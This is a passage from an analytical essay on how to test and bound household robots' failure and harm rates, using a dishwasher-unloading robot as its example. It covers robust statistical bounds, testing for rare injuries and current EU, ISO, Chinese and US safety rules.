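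These observed rates don't allow for sampling error. For a home picked in advance, 10 breakages in 50 give an exact 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. But the tester picked this home because it had the most breakages, and the highest of 20 results is partly luck. Correcting for this lowers the bottom of the interval to about 6.5%. The top needs no correction as an upper limit on the worst true rate among the 20 homes. The upper limit for the home that is truly worst is at or above its true rate at least 97.5% of the time, and the limit for the home with the most breakages is at least as high as that home's limit.

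The worst-tested-home bound does not cover homes unlike all 20. Even if a new home is exchangeable with the tested ones, there is up to a 1 in 21 chance that its true rate is higher than any of theirs. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) lets each source's distribution vary within its own Wasserstein set before mixing the sources. For the dishwasher robot, this would include a home like the worst one but with slightly wetter glasses. The tester would then have to choose a radius for every tested home.

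### Where each tester makes the choice

In falsification, the tester sets the limits of the scene space and decides which scenes are realistic. The hypothetical grasp fails at friction coefficients below 0.2, so a search from 0.05 upwards finds failures and one from 0.2 upwards finds none. Raising the lower limit from 0.05 to 0.2 therefore reduces the bound over all distributions from 100% to zero.

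Calling a scene realistic only requires giving it some probability above zero, not stating a whole distribution. That is enough to justify reporting a failure the search found, but not to support a claim of robustness when the search found none. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a worst-case bound over a set of scenes also holds in 95% of cases if the set contains 95% of the probability. Whether the set contains that much depends on P. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that testers state which conditions they covered and claim robustness only for those.

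In a robust bound, the tester chooses a centre, a distance and a radius. The density-ratio bound with a factor of five would fall from 10% to 5.3% if the tester left the worst home out of the centre. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the choice of distance determines which changes count as small. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, the middle level of camera blur lowered the policy's performance by 51 percentage points and the middle level of change in starting position lowered it by only 15, but a distance that counted levels would treat the two changes as equally large.

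In a hierarchical model, the main choice is how to recruit the homes. The shape of the Beta curve affects the estimated tail, but no curve can correct for a group of homes that the tester never visited.

The choice of tasks can also involve an unstated choice of distribution. ElMallah and colleagues screened their simulated homes for required items and for what the robot could reach and carry, and about two thirds of the combinations of home and task passed. This screening makes sense for testing a model's decisions, but a buyer would also want to know if their kitchen was in the third that failed.

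### Whether tested homes are exchangeable with customers' homes

The hierarchical model's predictions for a new home hold only if that home is exchangeable with the tested ones. The most common threat to this assumption is testing in volunteers' homes. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* reported that the robot maker 1X was looking for people interested in sharing their homes with its humanoid. Such people's homes probably differ from homes chosen at random.

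Suppose the two-cluster model is right, and 10% of the tested homes are hard ones with a breakage rate of 15%, while the rest have a rate of 0.56%. If owners of hard homes volunteer half as often as other owners, about 18% of all homes are hard, and the average breakage rate across all homes is 3.2%, compared with 2% in the tested homes. Testing more volunteers would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

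However, trial volunteers should be compared with customers, who are not a random sample of households either. Fortune (2026) reported that 1X's robot Neo costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a trial may closely resemble the first buyers, but the resemblance will weaken as the price falls and other people start buying.

If the 20 homes are tidier than usual, the tester can give the untidy ones more weight, as long as some are untidy and the tester records how tidy each home is. Reweighting homes doesn't help if owners tidy up before the tester arrives, because the scenes within each home then differ between the test and ordinary use. The sets that let each home vary could cover that difference.

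A launch in another country is the hardest case. Racks, glasses and washing habits may all differ, and a test in one country contains no information about how much countries differ. The maker could try a few homes there first. If five new homes were exchangeable with the original 20, there would be only a 3.3% chance that the two homes with the most breakages were both new, so that result would be good evidence of a difference. An unremarkable result would be weak evidence of no difference, because a problem could easily fail to appear in only five homes.

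*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a larger test, in which the company Figure had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Thirty homes are enough to calculate a distribution-free 95% limit for a new home, but whether that limit would apply to a buyer's home in another city depends on how Figure found the 30.

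### Four ways to set a radius

If exchangeability is doubtful, the tester can build an ambiguity set around the distribution of the test homes, but then has to specify how far from that distribution the set extends.

In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) study robots that plan paths under unknown disturbances, and use the sample size to set the radius of a set of possible distributions. They use some of their samples to divide the space into boxes, count how many of the remaining samples fall in each box, and calculate exact binomial limits on each box's probability. The radius comes from the largest Wasserstein distance that these limits allow. With the stated confidence, the set contains the true distribution within the boxes.

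This is a real guarantee, but it requires independent samples from the distribution that the robot will face. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) relies on the same condition. So does *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021), which guarantees success in 80% to 95% of new environments for simulated drone flight and mug grasping. A radius based on sample size covers only sampling error, so it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. After a million unloadings in volunteers' homes, the set would be tiny and would probably exclude the distribution in customers' homes.

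The factor in a density-ratio bound can be based on measured differences between homes. Suppose wet wine glasses stood in the upper rack in 4% of all test unloadings, but in 40% of those in the worst home. The scene that causes most breakages is then ten times as common in that home as in the test overall. A bound meant to cover a single buyer's home would need a factor of at least ten rather than five, which doubles the bound. A smaller factor may be enough for the average over all customers, because the differences between their homes partly cancel. The weakness of this method is that the next group of customers may differ from the 20 test homes by more than those homes differ from each other.

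*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) assumes that the true distribution lies within a known radius of a central distribution. Its distance limits the largest change to any scene, not the average change. The mathematics that follows is sound, but the assumption needs support from elsewhere. Still, if every maker has to use the same centre and radius, the resulting bounds are comparable even if the radius is wrong.

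The tester can also work in reverse, stating what failure rate would be unacceptable and reporting how far the distribution must move to reach it. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) define a system's stability as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence at which its average loss passes a chosen threshold. They argue that people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible divergence. They compare this with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which convinced people partly because an unrecorded factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the link.

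For the dishwasher robot and a limit of 5%, the reversed radii are:

| Distance from the centre | Starting from 2% | Starting from the upper limit of 2.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Density ratio | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Chi-squared | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.016 | 0.0065 |

Few readers could judge a divergence of 0.016. The change is easier to judge if only the mix of tested homes can vary. The total variation radius is then 0.15, so homes like the worst one would have to make up 20% of the total instead of 5%. A maker's sales staff might have a view on whether that is likely.

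The reversed radius leaves the choice of distribution to the reader. *The s-value* (2021), which applies the same idea to statistical findings, says that thresholds should generally depend on how much shift people expect between settings, which nobody knows for homes. A reversed Kullback–Leibler radius also ignores scenes that never arose in the test. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) avoids this by using separate penalties for altering a scene and for making a group of scenes more common, but the tester must then choose both penalties.

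The reversed radius is the easiest of the four to defend when there are no data on customers, because it involves no claims about them. Once such data exist, a measured radius is better.

### What simulation can and cannot supply

Simulators don't provide measured radii, because comparing simulation with reality shows only how wrong the simulated chance of failure in each scene is, not how often the scene occurs in homes.

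The usual measure of a simulator is how well its scores correlate with real results, but this can mislead even for the chance of failure, because a simulator that overstated every success rate by 20 points could have a correlation of 1. The overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a learned video simulator with a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired episodes had the same outcome between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality, and so easier to knock out of place. Simulation can also understate success. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy succeeded every time on one real task but only 80% of the time in simulation.

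*MANIGUARD* (2026) provides the most relevant result for breakages. It compared three policies in twelve matched conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs in each. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success but 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. With only twelve points, the true correlation for violations could still be moderate. Violations seen in simulation did recur on the real arm. For example, one policy opened a drawer only after knocking over an object in both settings. This favours using simulators to find failures, but not to estimate how often they occur.

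Testers can correct a simulator with paired trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use an estimate of this form:

failure rate = simulated rate over many scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenes.

Suppose 10,000 simulated unloadings give a breakage rate of 1%, and 200 run both in reality and in simulation give 3% in reality and 1.5% in simulation. The corrected rate is then 1% + (3% − 1.5%) = 2.5%. The method reduced the number of hardware trials by 20% to 25% in the experiments, but gave no benefit where simulation predicted reality poorly. It assumes that the tester draws all the scenes independently from the distribution of interest, so the tester must still choose which homes to test in.

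Measuring the gap between a robot and its model as a single number also requires a distribution. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) give a robot and its model the same starting state and command, record how far apart they end up, and take the largest difference over N trials. With 300 trials, they can be 95% confident that the difference will stay within this maximum in at least 99% of cases drawn from the same distribution. The experimenter picks that distribution, and the researchers expect the choice to differ from system to system. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), they show that the gap for one walking robot depends on where it walks, so a gap measured in a laboratory may be too small for a kitchen.

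*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It assumes that the simulator is close to reality and does not measure the difference between the two.

### Using a search inside a Wasserstein bound

The Wasserstein bound from Blanchet and Murthy needs each test scene's distance to the nearest failure. A search can estimate this distance by looking for the smallest change to the scene that makes the robot fail.

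A search may miss the nearest failure, so the estimated distances can be too long but not too short. When they are too long, failures seem to use more of the budget than they do, and the bound comes out too low. For the grasp that a tester tried only at friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.2, with a budget that allows an average change of 0.01, the correct bound is about 7.5%. If the search found failures only below 0.1 and missed those between 0.1 and 0.2, the tester would report about 4.5%.

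This error is worse than an incomplete list of failures, because a reader will take the bound as a guarantee. With one parameter, if tests are 0.01 apart and every failing range is wider than that, the tester can make the bound safe by subtracting 0.01 from each distance. With eight parameters, the gaps between tests are so large that a similar correction would often reduce the distances to nearly zero and push the bound close to 100%. The tester should then call the result an estimate.

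### What data would settle the dispute

The useful data that would be easiest to collect are records of scenes, even without results. Robots already in homes could log how often a wet wine glass stands in the upper rack. If the share were 12% among customers and 4% in the test, the ratio would be three, so a factor of five would be large enough for that feature. Measuring how often rare combinations of features occur would take far more logs.

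Breakage counts from a random sample of customers' homes would test exchangeability directly. The sample should include homes where people have stopped using the robot, since they may have stopped because it broke things.

One launch would show only how far one group of customers differed from one set of test homes. A maker, or several makers together, could record that distance after every launch. If launches were exchangeable, the next distance would exceed the largest of 19 earlier ones at most 5% of the time, so the record would give testers evidence for choosing the radius. If the distances were small, testers could mostly rely on the hierarchical average. If they were large and erratic, a bound that covered them might be too high to be useful, and a maker entering a new market could offer little beyond the list of failures and a fresh test in local homes.

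## Whether any of the three can speak about rare, serious harm

The dishwasher robot broke something in 20 of 1,000 unloadings, but it scalded nobody and started no fires. A household robot could do both, and most buyers would worry more about one fire than about a year of broken plates. Such events may be too rare to appear in any test of affordable size, so claims about how often they happen must rest mostly on assumptions or other kinds of evidence.

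### How much testing a low rate needs

By the rule of three, 1,000 unloadings without a scald give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the scald rate. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million independent unloadings without a scald, or about 4.7 million if one scald occurs. A test fleet of 1,000 robots, each unloading one dishwasher a day, would take more than eight years to reach three million. Even a rate of one in a million would mean about 36 scalds a year if 100,000 customers' robots each did one unloading a day.

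Researchers on self-driving cars face the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses requirements for "ultra-high reliability", which are so strict that confirming them from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing.

The number of homes imposes a separate limit. Suppose a tester runs enough episodes in each of 20 homes to know for certain whether the robot is dangerous there, and finds that none of the homes is dangerous. If a share s of all homes were dangerous, the chance of drawing 20 safe ones would be (1 − s)^20, which equals 5% when s is about 14%. Up to about 14% of homes could therefore still be dangerous, however many episodes the tester ran in each one. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 299 homes, and lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

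The 14% is also a best case, because 50 unloadings are too few to identify a dangerous home. If the robot scalds someone once in 1,000 unloadings in such a home, there is a 95% chance that 50 unloadings will include no scalds. Even if every home were this dangerous, there would be a 37% chance of no scalds in the whole test of 1,000 unloadings.

### Robust bounds when the centre's rate is tiny

A robust bound can at least give a figure for rare harm, but the figure depends almost entirely on the type of ambiguity set. The table applies the four earlier sets, with the same sizes, to three failure rates under the centre:

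| Ambiguity set | Centre 2% | Centre 1 in 10,000 | Centre 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, d = 0.05 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Kullback–Leibler, r = 0.1 | 10.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Chi-squared, r = 0.1 | 6.4% | 0.33% | 0.032% |
| Density ratio, k = 5 | 10.0% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

When the failure rate under the centre is 2%, the highest of the three bounds is less than twice the lowest. When it is 1 in 10,000, the total variation bound is about 100 times the density-ratio bound, and the Kullback–Leibler bound is about 225 times the rate under the centre. If a maker reduced that rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the Kullback–Leibler bound would only halve and the total variation bound would hardly change.

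The sets differ in how much more common they let a rare scene become. Making a 1-in-10,000 event 225 times as common raises its probability to only 2.3%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over all scenes, so it stays small despite this change. The density-ratio set rules out the change because it lets nothing become more than five times as common as in the test. Its low bound is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that dangerous scenes obey that limit. The set also still requires test episodes, because 1,000 unloadings without a scald give an upper limit of 0.3% in the test, which the set raises to 1.5%.

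Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, worked out how such bounds behave as the event becomes rarer. If p is the centre's rate, the chi-squared bound eventually shrinks in proportion to √p, so a robot that is 100 times safer under the centre gets a bound only ten times lower. The Kullback–Leibler bound shrinks even more slowly, in proportion to 1/ln(1/p). With another divergence, triangle discrimination, the bound approaches a constant. At a radius of 0.1, that constant is about 9.5%, however safe the robot is under the centre.

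Wasserstein sets have a similar problem. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) studies the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases, where the loss is a number such as peak grip force. Suppose the set allows an average change of 0.01 newtons per episode. By Deo's formula, this raises the average force in the worst 5% of episodes by at most 0.2 newtons. In the worst 1 in 10,000, it can raise the average by 100 newtons, because the whole change can be concentrated in those few episodes. A change that seems negligible on average can therefore include a risk of crushed fingers.

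### Sets designed for rare events

One remedy is to penalise large ratios more heavily. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* with Rényi divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence at one end and leads to the density-ratio limit at the other. They explain that the Kullback–Leibler divergence controls only the mean of the ratio's logarithm, but a useful bound on rare events needs control over all its moments, including the higher ones that respond to extreme ratios.

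The bounds from the members in between can be much less extreme. The chi-squared set in the table requires the squared ratio to average at most 1.1 over scenes from the centre. If the tester instead requires the fourth power of the ratio to average at most 1.3, which defines a Rényi set of order 4, then a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at the centre gives a bound of 0.074%. That is about seven times the centre's rate, compared with 33 times for the chi-squared set.

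Birrell and colleagues go further and let the user specify how quickly large ratios must become rare. A tester might say that at most one test scene in 1,000 is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, at most one in 100,000 more than 100 times as common, and so on. They reasonably call the result a stress test, since it works out the consequences of a kind of error that the user has to specify. In one of their examples, a set of 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, very few batteries failed exceptionally early or late. The data therefore provide little information about the failures that matter most, and a more refined divergence cannot make up for the missing data.

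Deo's remedy is a rate-preserving set. The tester estimates the distribution of losses at a level where there are still enough observations, say the worst 5% of grip forces, and extrapolates the rest using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. The set is centred on this extrapolation and uses a divergence that penalises large ratios so severely that it excludes any distribution with a heavier tail. Deo proves that, over a range of radii, the worst-case risk then grows at the same rate as the true risk further into the tail. For heavy-tailed losses, the guarantee covers only the logarithm of the risk, so the worst-case and true risks can still differ by a large factor.

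Extrapolating from milder values to rare, severe ones works for quantities such as force or temperature, if they follow one of the standard tail patterns. It doesn't work for a yes-or-no record of fires, which has no milder values. Even for force, it fails if the worst injuries have a different cause from ordinary hard grips, such as a loose sensor.

With enough data, ordinary sets need not inflate the risk estimate much. Birghila and colleagues applied two of them to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims, fitting the tail to the largest 5% and estimating each set's radius from the data. Both worst-case tails were only slightly more conservative than the usual 95% confidence interval. But those claims included about 108 large losses, and a robot test with no scalds provides no comparable data on severe harm.

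### Faster calculations still need a distribution

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) presents Distributionally Robust Importance Sampling (DRIS), a method for reducing the computation needed to find a worst-case probability by simulation. DRIS assumes that the nominal distribution, which is the centre of the set of distributions considered, is normal and that the dangerous scenes form a single convex region, one without dents or gaps. The user also supplies a Wasserstein radius, which here limits the average squared change to a scene.

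DRIS follows the two steps of Blanchet and Murthy's bound. It first finds how far the budget can expand the dangerous region, then finds the nominal probability of the expanded region. Plain simulation would hardly ever produce a scene in the expanded region, so DRIS draws scenes near the region's nearest edge and reweights them, as in ordinary importance sampling. It uses the same draws for both steps.

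Ahn and colleagues prove that DRIS has vanishing relative error, meaning that for a fixed, large number of draws, its error as a percentage of the answer approaches zero as the event becomes rarer. With plain simulation, that percentage grows. In their rarest two-dimensional example, the worst-case probability was about 3.1 in a million. With ten million draws, the margin of error was 20% of that figure for plain simulation and 0.04% for DRIS.

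That precision applies only to the computation. In the same example, the probability under the nominal distribution is about 8.5 in a billion, and a radius of just 0.001 multiplies it by roughly 360. In the most common case Ahn and colleagues consider, the same radius multiplies the probability by only 1.8. The radius therefore matters most for the rarest events, where evidence for choosing it is hardest to get. A household robot would also rarely meet the geometric condition, because wet glasses and a loose rack could cause accidents in two separate regions of the scene space. Ahn and colleagues leave non-convex regions and other nominal distributions to future work.

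*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a fast statistical model that predicts where a system will fail. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one in a likely failure region. It then estimates the probability of failure by weighting the predicted failures by an assumed distribution over scenes.

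The main trial tested a neural network that finds runways in simulated camera images. The researchers varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed in 571 of 999 tests, but the estimated failure probability was only 0.58%, because the search had concentrated on failures. Plain sampling from the assumed distribution would have produced about six failures in the same number of tests. The researchers stress that the estimate depends largely on that distribution, and recommend learning it from flight data. This could plausibly work for aircraft because pilots aim for a standard approach angle, but homes have no comparable standard for how objects such as wine glasses are placed.

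When the scene model is invented, the failure probability describes the invented world, and small changes to that world can greatly change the probability of rare events. Suppose the hypothetical grasp fails at friction coefficients below 0.2, and friction is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.08, the failure rate is about 0.3 in a million. At 0.10 it is 32 in a million, and at 0.12 it is 430 in a million. Nobody knows the spread of friction in kitchens that precisely. The map of failures is more durable than the failure rate, because a reader who rejects the assumed distribution can apply another to the same map without running new tests.

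### The worst homes in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model's figure for the worst 1% of homes comes mainly from the assumed shape of the distribution of breakage rates. The Beta curve fitted to the dishwasher test implies a rate of at least 22% in the worst 1% of homes, with an average of about 29%. A population in which 90% of homes have a rate of 0.46%, 9% have a rate of 11%, and 1% have a rate of 60% has the same overall average of 2%. It also fits the 20 homes practically as well, because the probability of the observed results is within about 10% of their probability under the Beta curve. Yet in the worst 1% of homes in this population, the robot breaks something about twice as often as the Beta curve implies.

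A statistician may prefer the Beta curve because it has fewer adjustable numbers than the second population. Simplicity is a reason to choose a model when the data fit both equally well, but a buyer can't infer from it whether the robot performs terribly in a few kitchens.

For scalds, there isn't even a count to fit a curve to. Suppose the average rate is 1 in 100,000 unloadings. Every home might have this rate, or 1% of homes might have a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest a rate of zero. In both cases, the chance of seeing no scalds in the dishwasher test is about 99%. Over a year of daily unloadings, however, every household has a 0.4% chance of a scald in the first case, while the 1% at risk in the second case have a 31% chance.

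Testing more homes helps, but general results show that the gains may be slow when each home supplies few episodes. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t trials per individual are enough to estimate the first t moments of the population of rates, and to recover the population itself with an average error of order 1/t. With 50 trials per home, an error of that order would be far larger than a rate near one in a million. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves that over a wide range of t the best achievable error is of order 1/√(t log N), where N is the number of individuals, so going from 1,000 homes to a million would cut the error by only about 29%. These guarantees are for the hardest populations. A tester would easily spot a home with a 60% breakage rate, but would find it much harder to tell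 a home with one scald per 1,000 unloadings from a safe one.

### One credible route to a fire

Defenders of falsification can reply that a repair doesn't have to wait for a failure rate. If a tester shows that the robot can put a tea towel on a lit burner, the maker should prevent it, whether it would happen once a year or once a century. Two incidents show what such evidence looks like outside a laboratory. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video in which a humanoid accidentally kicks a child in the chest. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. Neither incident provides a rate, but engineers can still ask whether a robot should swing its leg that fast near people, or whether a fall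 should be able to cause sparks.

This reply is convincing when the repair is cheap. Suppose a $5 heat sensor would prevent a burn whose harm, including the suffering, is valued at $5 million. The sensor is worth fitting if the chance of the burn during the robot's life is more than one in a million. A maker who has reproduced the accident with an ordinary towel and stove can reasonably judge that the chance is higher than that. If the repair costs $500, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000, and the maker needs some idea of how often the accident happens. Repairs can also create new dangers. For example, a robot that stops whenever it senses heat may stop while holding a hot pan over a child.

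Ulanoff wants robots kept away from people until they are "100% safe", but falsification cannot establish that because a search may miss failures. Showing one way a robot can start a fire is a good reason to change its design, but failing to find other ways is a much weaker reason to approve a design.

### Evidence that would help

Physical limits on force, heat and speed are the most useful addition, because they do not depend on how common each scene is. If a gripper's motor cannot exert enough force to break a finger, the gripper won't break one in any kitchen, including kitchens unlike those in the test. The part that limits the force could still fail, but engineers can study that risk in bench tests. Each limit protects only against the kind of harm it addresses, so a robot too weak to crush a hand can still tip over a pan of boiling water.

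Such evidence can also reduce the amount of testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a partly specified prior belief and assumes the worst case for the unspecified part. Suppose that engineers' analysis justifies 90% confidence that the scald rate is at most one in 10 million. About 830,000 unloadings without a scald would then give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, compared with three million on test evidence alone. If the analysis justifies only 50% confidence, about 3.3 million are needed, so the prior belief does not reduce testing. The paper warns that claims of ultra-high reliability require very strong prior beliefs. Engineers would have to defend the 90% figure.

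Near misses are more common than injuries, so a tester can count them. If the robot spills hot water in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and somebody is within reach in 1% of those spills, the rate of likely scalds is one in a million. Estimating the spill rate takes tens of thousands of episodes, not millions. But the multiplication fails if the tester measures how often people are nearby in general. People may come closer because the robot is struggling with a pan, so the tester has to record where people are during the spills.

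Reports from robots already in use are the only source large enough to measure very low rates directly, and they can reveal harms that a test of the policy would miss. Воробьева (2026), in *Кома и ожоги 75 % тела*, reports that a robot vacuum cleaner exploded in an Australian flat and left a 27-year-old man in a coma, with burns to 75% of his body. The battery caused the explosion, so even a perfect cleaning policy would not have prevented it. This single news report does not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted how many similar vacuums ran safely.

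A maker with 100,000 robots each doing one unloading a day could collect three million unloadings in a month. To interpret the result, the maker would have to know what share of scalds go unreported. If owners report only one in ten, a month without a report limits the true rate to about 1 in 100,000, rather than the 1 in a million that full reporting would support. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, since *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A maker that updates the policy every fortnight would never collect a month of data on one version, so it would have to show that the updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

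## Which statements a regulator can rely on

A regulator decides whether a household robot may go on sale, whether its maker must change it, and whether the maker must recall robots already in homes. To order a change, the regulator may only need to know that the robot can injure somebody in an ordinary kitchen and that a repair exists. To order a recall, it also needs to know how many robots have the fault and how severe the injuries could be. The decision about sales is the hardest, because nobody has data from customers' homes yet and most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the robot.

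The dishwasher robot's 2% breakage rate is a poor guide to how often it injures people. Suppose one breakage in 500 cuts somebody badly enough to need stitches. If 100,000 robots each did one unloading a day, they would cause 2,000 breakages and four such cuts every day. Another robot might break half as many glasses but cut more people, because it drops the glasses on the floor instead of cracking them in the rack.

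### Five tests

A regulator can put any statement about failures to five tests:

- The statement is true whenever its stated assumptions hold.
- An outsider can check it, by repeating the trials or redoing the calculation.
- The maker cannot improve it by choosing easy scenes.
- It concerns harm, and not only whether the robot finished its task.
- It remains meaningful after a software update, or when people in new kinds of homes buy the robot.

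A regulator needs more than the true and checkable statements that are often enough for a research paper, because the robot's maker profits from a good result and will keep changing the robot after the test. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet. Injuries are much rarer than failed tasks, so a statement about injuries needs far more data, and a bound that covers unfamiliar homes has to be looser than one that covers only the tested homes.

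### What current rules require

None of the main rules requires a maker to state a failure rate in homes.

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a hazard list and a reasoned judgement. It applies from 20 January 2027. There will be no transition period in which makers can choose between the old law and the new one, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers. The maker must first set out how people will use the machine, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour. The maker must then list the hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decide which risks to reduce. However, the general safety requirements set no maximum failure rate and do not specify which homes the probability refers to.

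Some requirements don't mention probability. For example, makers must pay particular attention to ensuring that no piece held by the machine falls or flies out. One reproducible case of a robot dropping a wet wine glass is evidence that it misses this objective. The maker still has a defence, because the law accepts that the state of the art may not allow every objective to be met, and then requires the maker to come as close as possible. The dispute would then be about whether a current robot could do better rather than how often the glass falls.

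Under the law, a software change can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, only if the maker did not foresee or plan it. The maker must consider planned updates in the original risk assessment. Machines must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so an authority can at least find out which version was running when somebody got hurt.

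The law may not cover every household robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, such as washing machines with Wi-Fi. It does not define "household appliance", so a maker might argue that a robot that unloads dishwashers is one.

The law's rule on noise comes closest to what a statistician would want. A maker who states a noise level must also state its uncertainty, the operating conditions and the measuring method. A similar requirement for breakages would exclude many of the percentages robot makers publish.

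International standards also rely on hazard lists and reasoned judgement. In the current edition of ISO 13482, on personal care robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014) lists the hazards in an annex. ISO registered the final draft of a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in July 2025, but had not yet published it when Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) covered the subject in September 2026. An earlier draft with the same title (ISO, 2024) covers hazards such as instability while carrying loads and wrong autonomous decisions. For most of them, it has headings for safe design, protective measures, user information, and verification and validation.

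In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the update for setting no limits and proposing no testing methods. The 2024 draft does provide for verification, so the complaint about limits is more persuasive than the one about testing. Without limits, two makers can both verify their designs carefully and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

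Walking robots need extra rules because they can fall over when they lose power. ISO's draft standard for robots that actively balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes household use and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which include success rates, take effect on 1 April 2027. The country's market regulator announced them in October 2026, according to the state broadcaster (央视网, *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布*, 2026). A lead drafter gave some of the figures to Beijing Daily (北京日报, *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026). A robot should succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, and at least 85% for objects that deform or break easily. Near people, it should move no faster than 0.5 metres a second. The standards for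 movement and manipulation are voluntary, according to 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026).

These rates measure task success in a test, not harm in homes. A robot that crushes 15 of 100 wine glasses and one that fails to lift 15 but leaves them intact both succeed 85% of the time. The speed limit is more useful for safety, because a slower robot hits people with less force in any home.

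A pass mark also means little without the number of attempts. Suppose the test for fragile objects had 20 attempts, so 17 successes were enough to pass. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 41% of the time. If its maker could run the test three times and report the best result, that chance would rise to about 80%.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Deciding whether a defect creates a substantial hazard requires a reasoned judgement based on factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold and the severity of the risk. Under the Commission's regulations, even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury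 is serious.

If a maker's own search finds a way its robot could burn someone, the maker may have to report it before any customer is hurt. That requirement is good for the public, but it gives cautious company lawyers a reason to discourage searching. A regulator that wants lists of failures may therefore have to require a minimum amount of searching.

### Five sentences and how to repair them

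The five sentences below could all appear in a maker's safety file. The maker chose the scenes behind each one, and none of them names a software version, so none passes the test on easy scenes or the test on updates. They differ on the other three:

| Sentence | True if its assumptions hold? | Can an outsider check it? | About harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "98% safe in homes" | It states no assumptions | No | Unclear |
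| "No failures found in 10,000 adversarial scenes" | Yes | Only with the scenes and the search program | Depends on what counts as a failure |
| "At most 7% under any shift of 0.05 in total variation" | Only if the test rate is exactly 2% | The arithmetic, but not the 0.05 | Breakages only |
| "About one home in eight exceeds 5%" | Only if the assumed curve is right | Only with the results for each home | Breakages only |
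| "The 5% limit holds up to this radius" | Yes, after allowing for sampling error | Yes, from the test counts | Breakages only |

**"98% safe in homes."** The word "safe" hides what happened in the other 2% of unloadings, and "homes" hides which homes. Both are easy to replace with facts:

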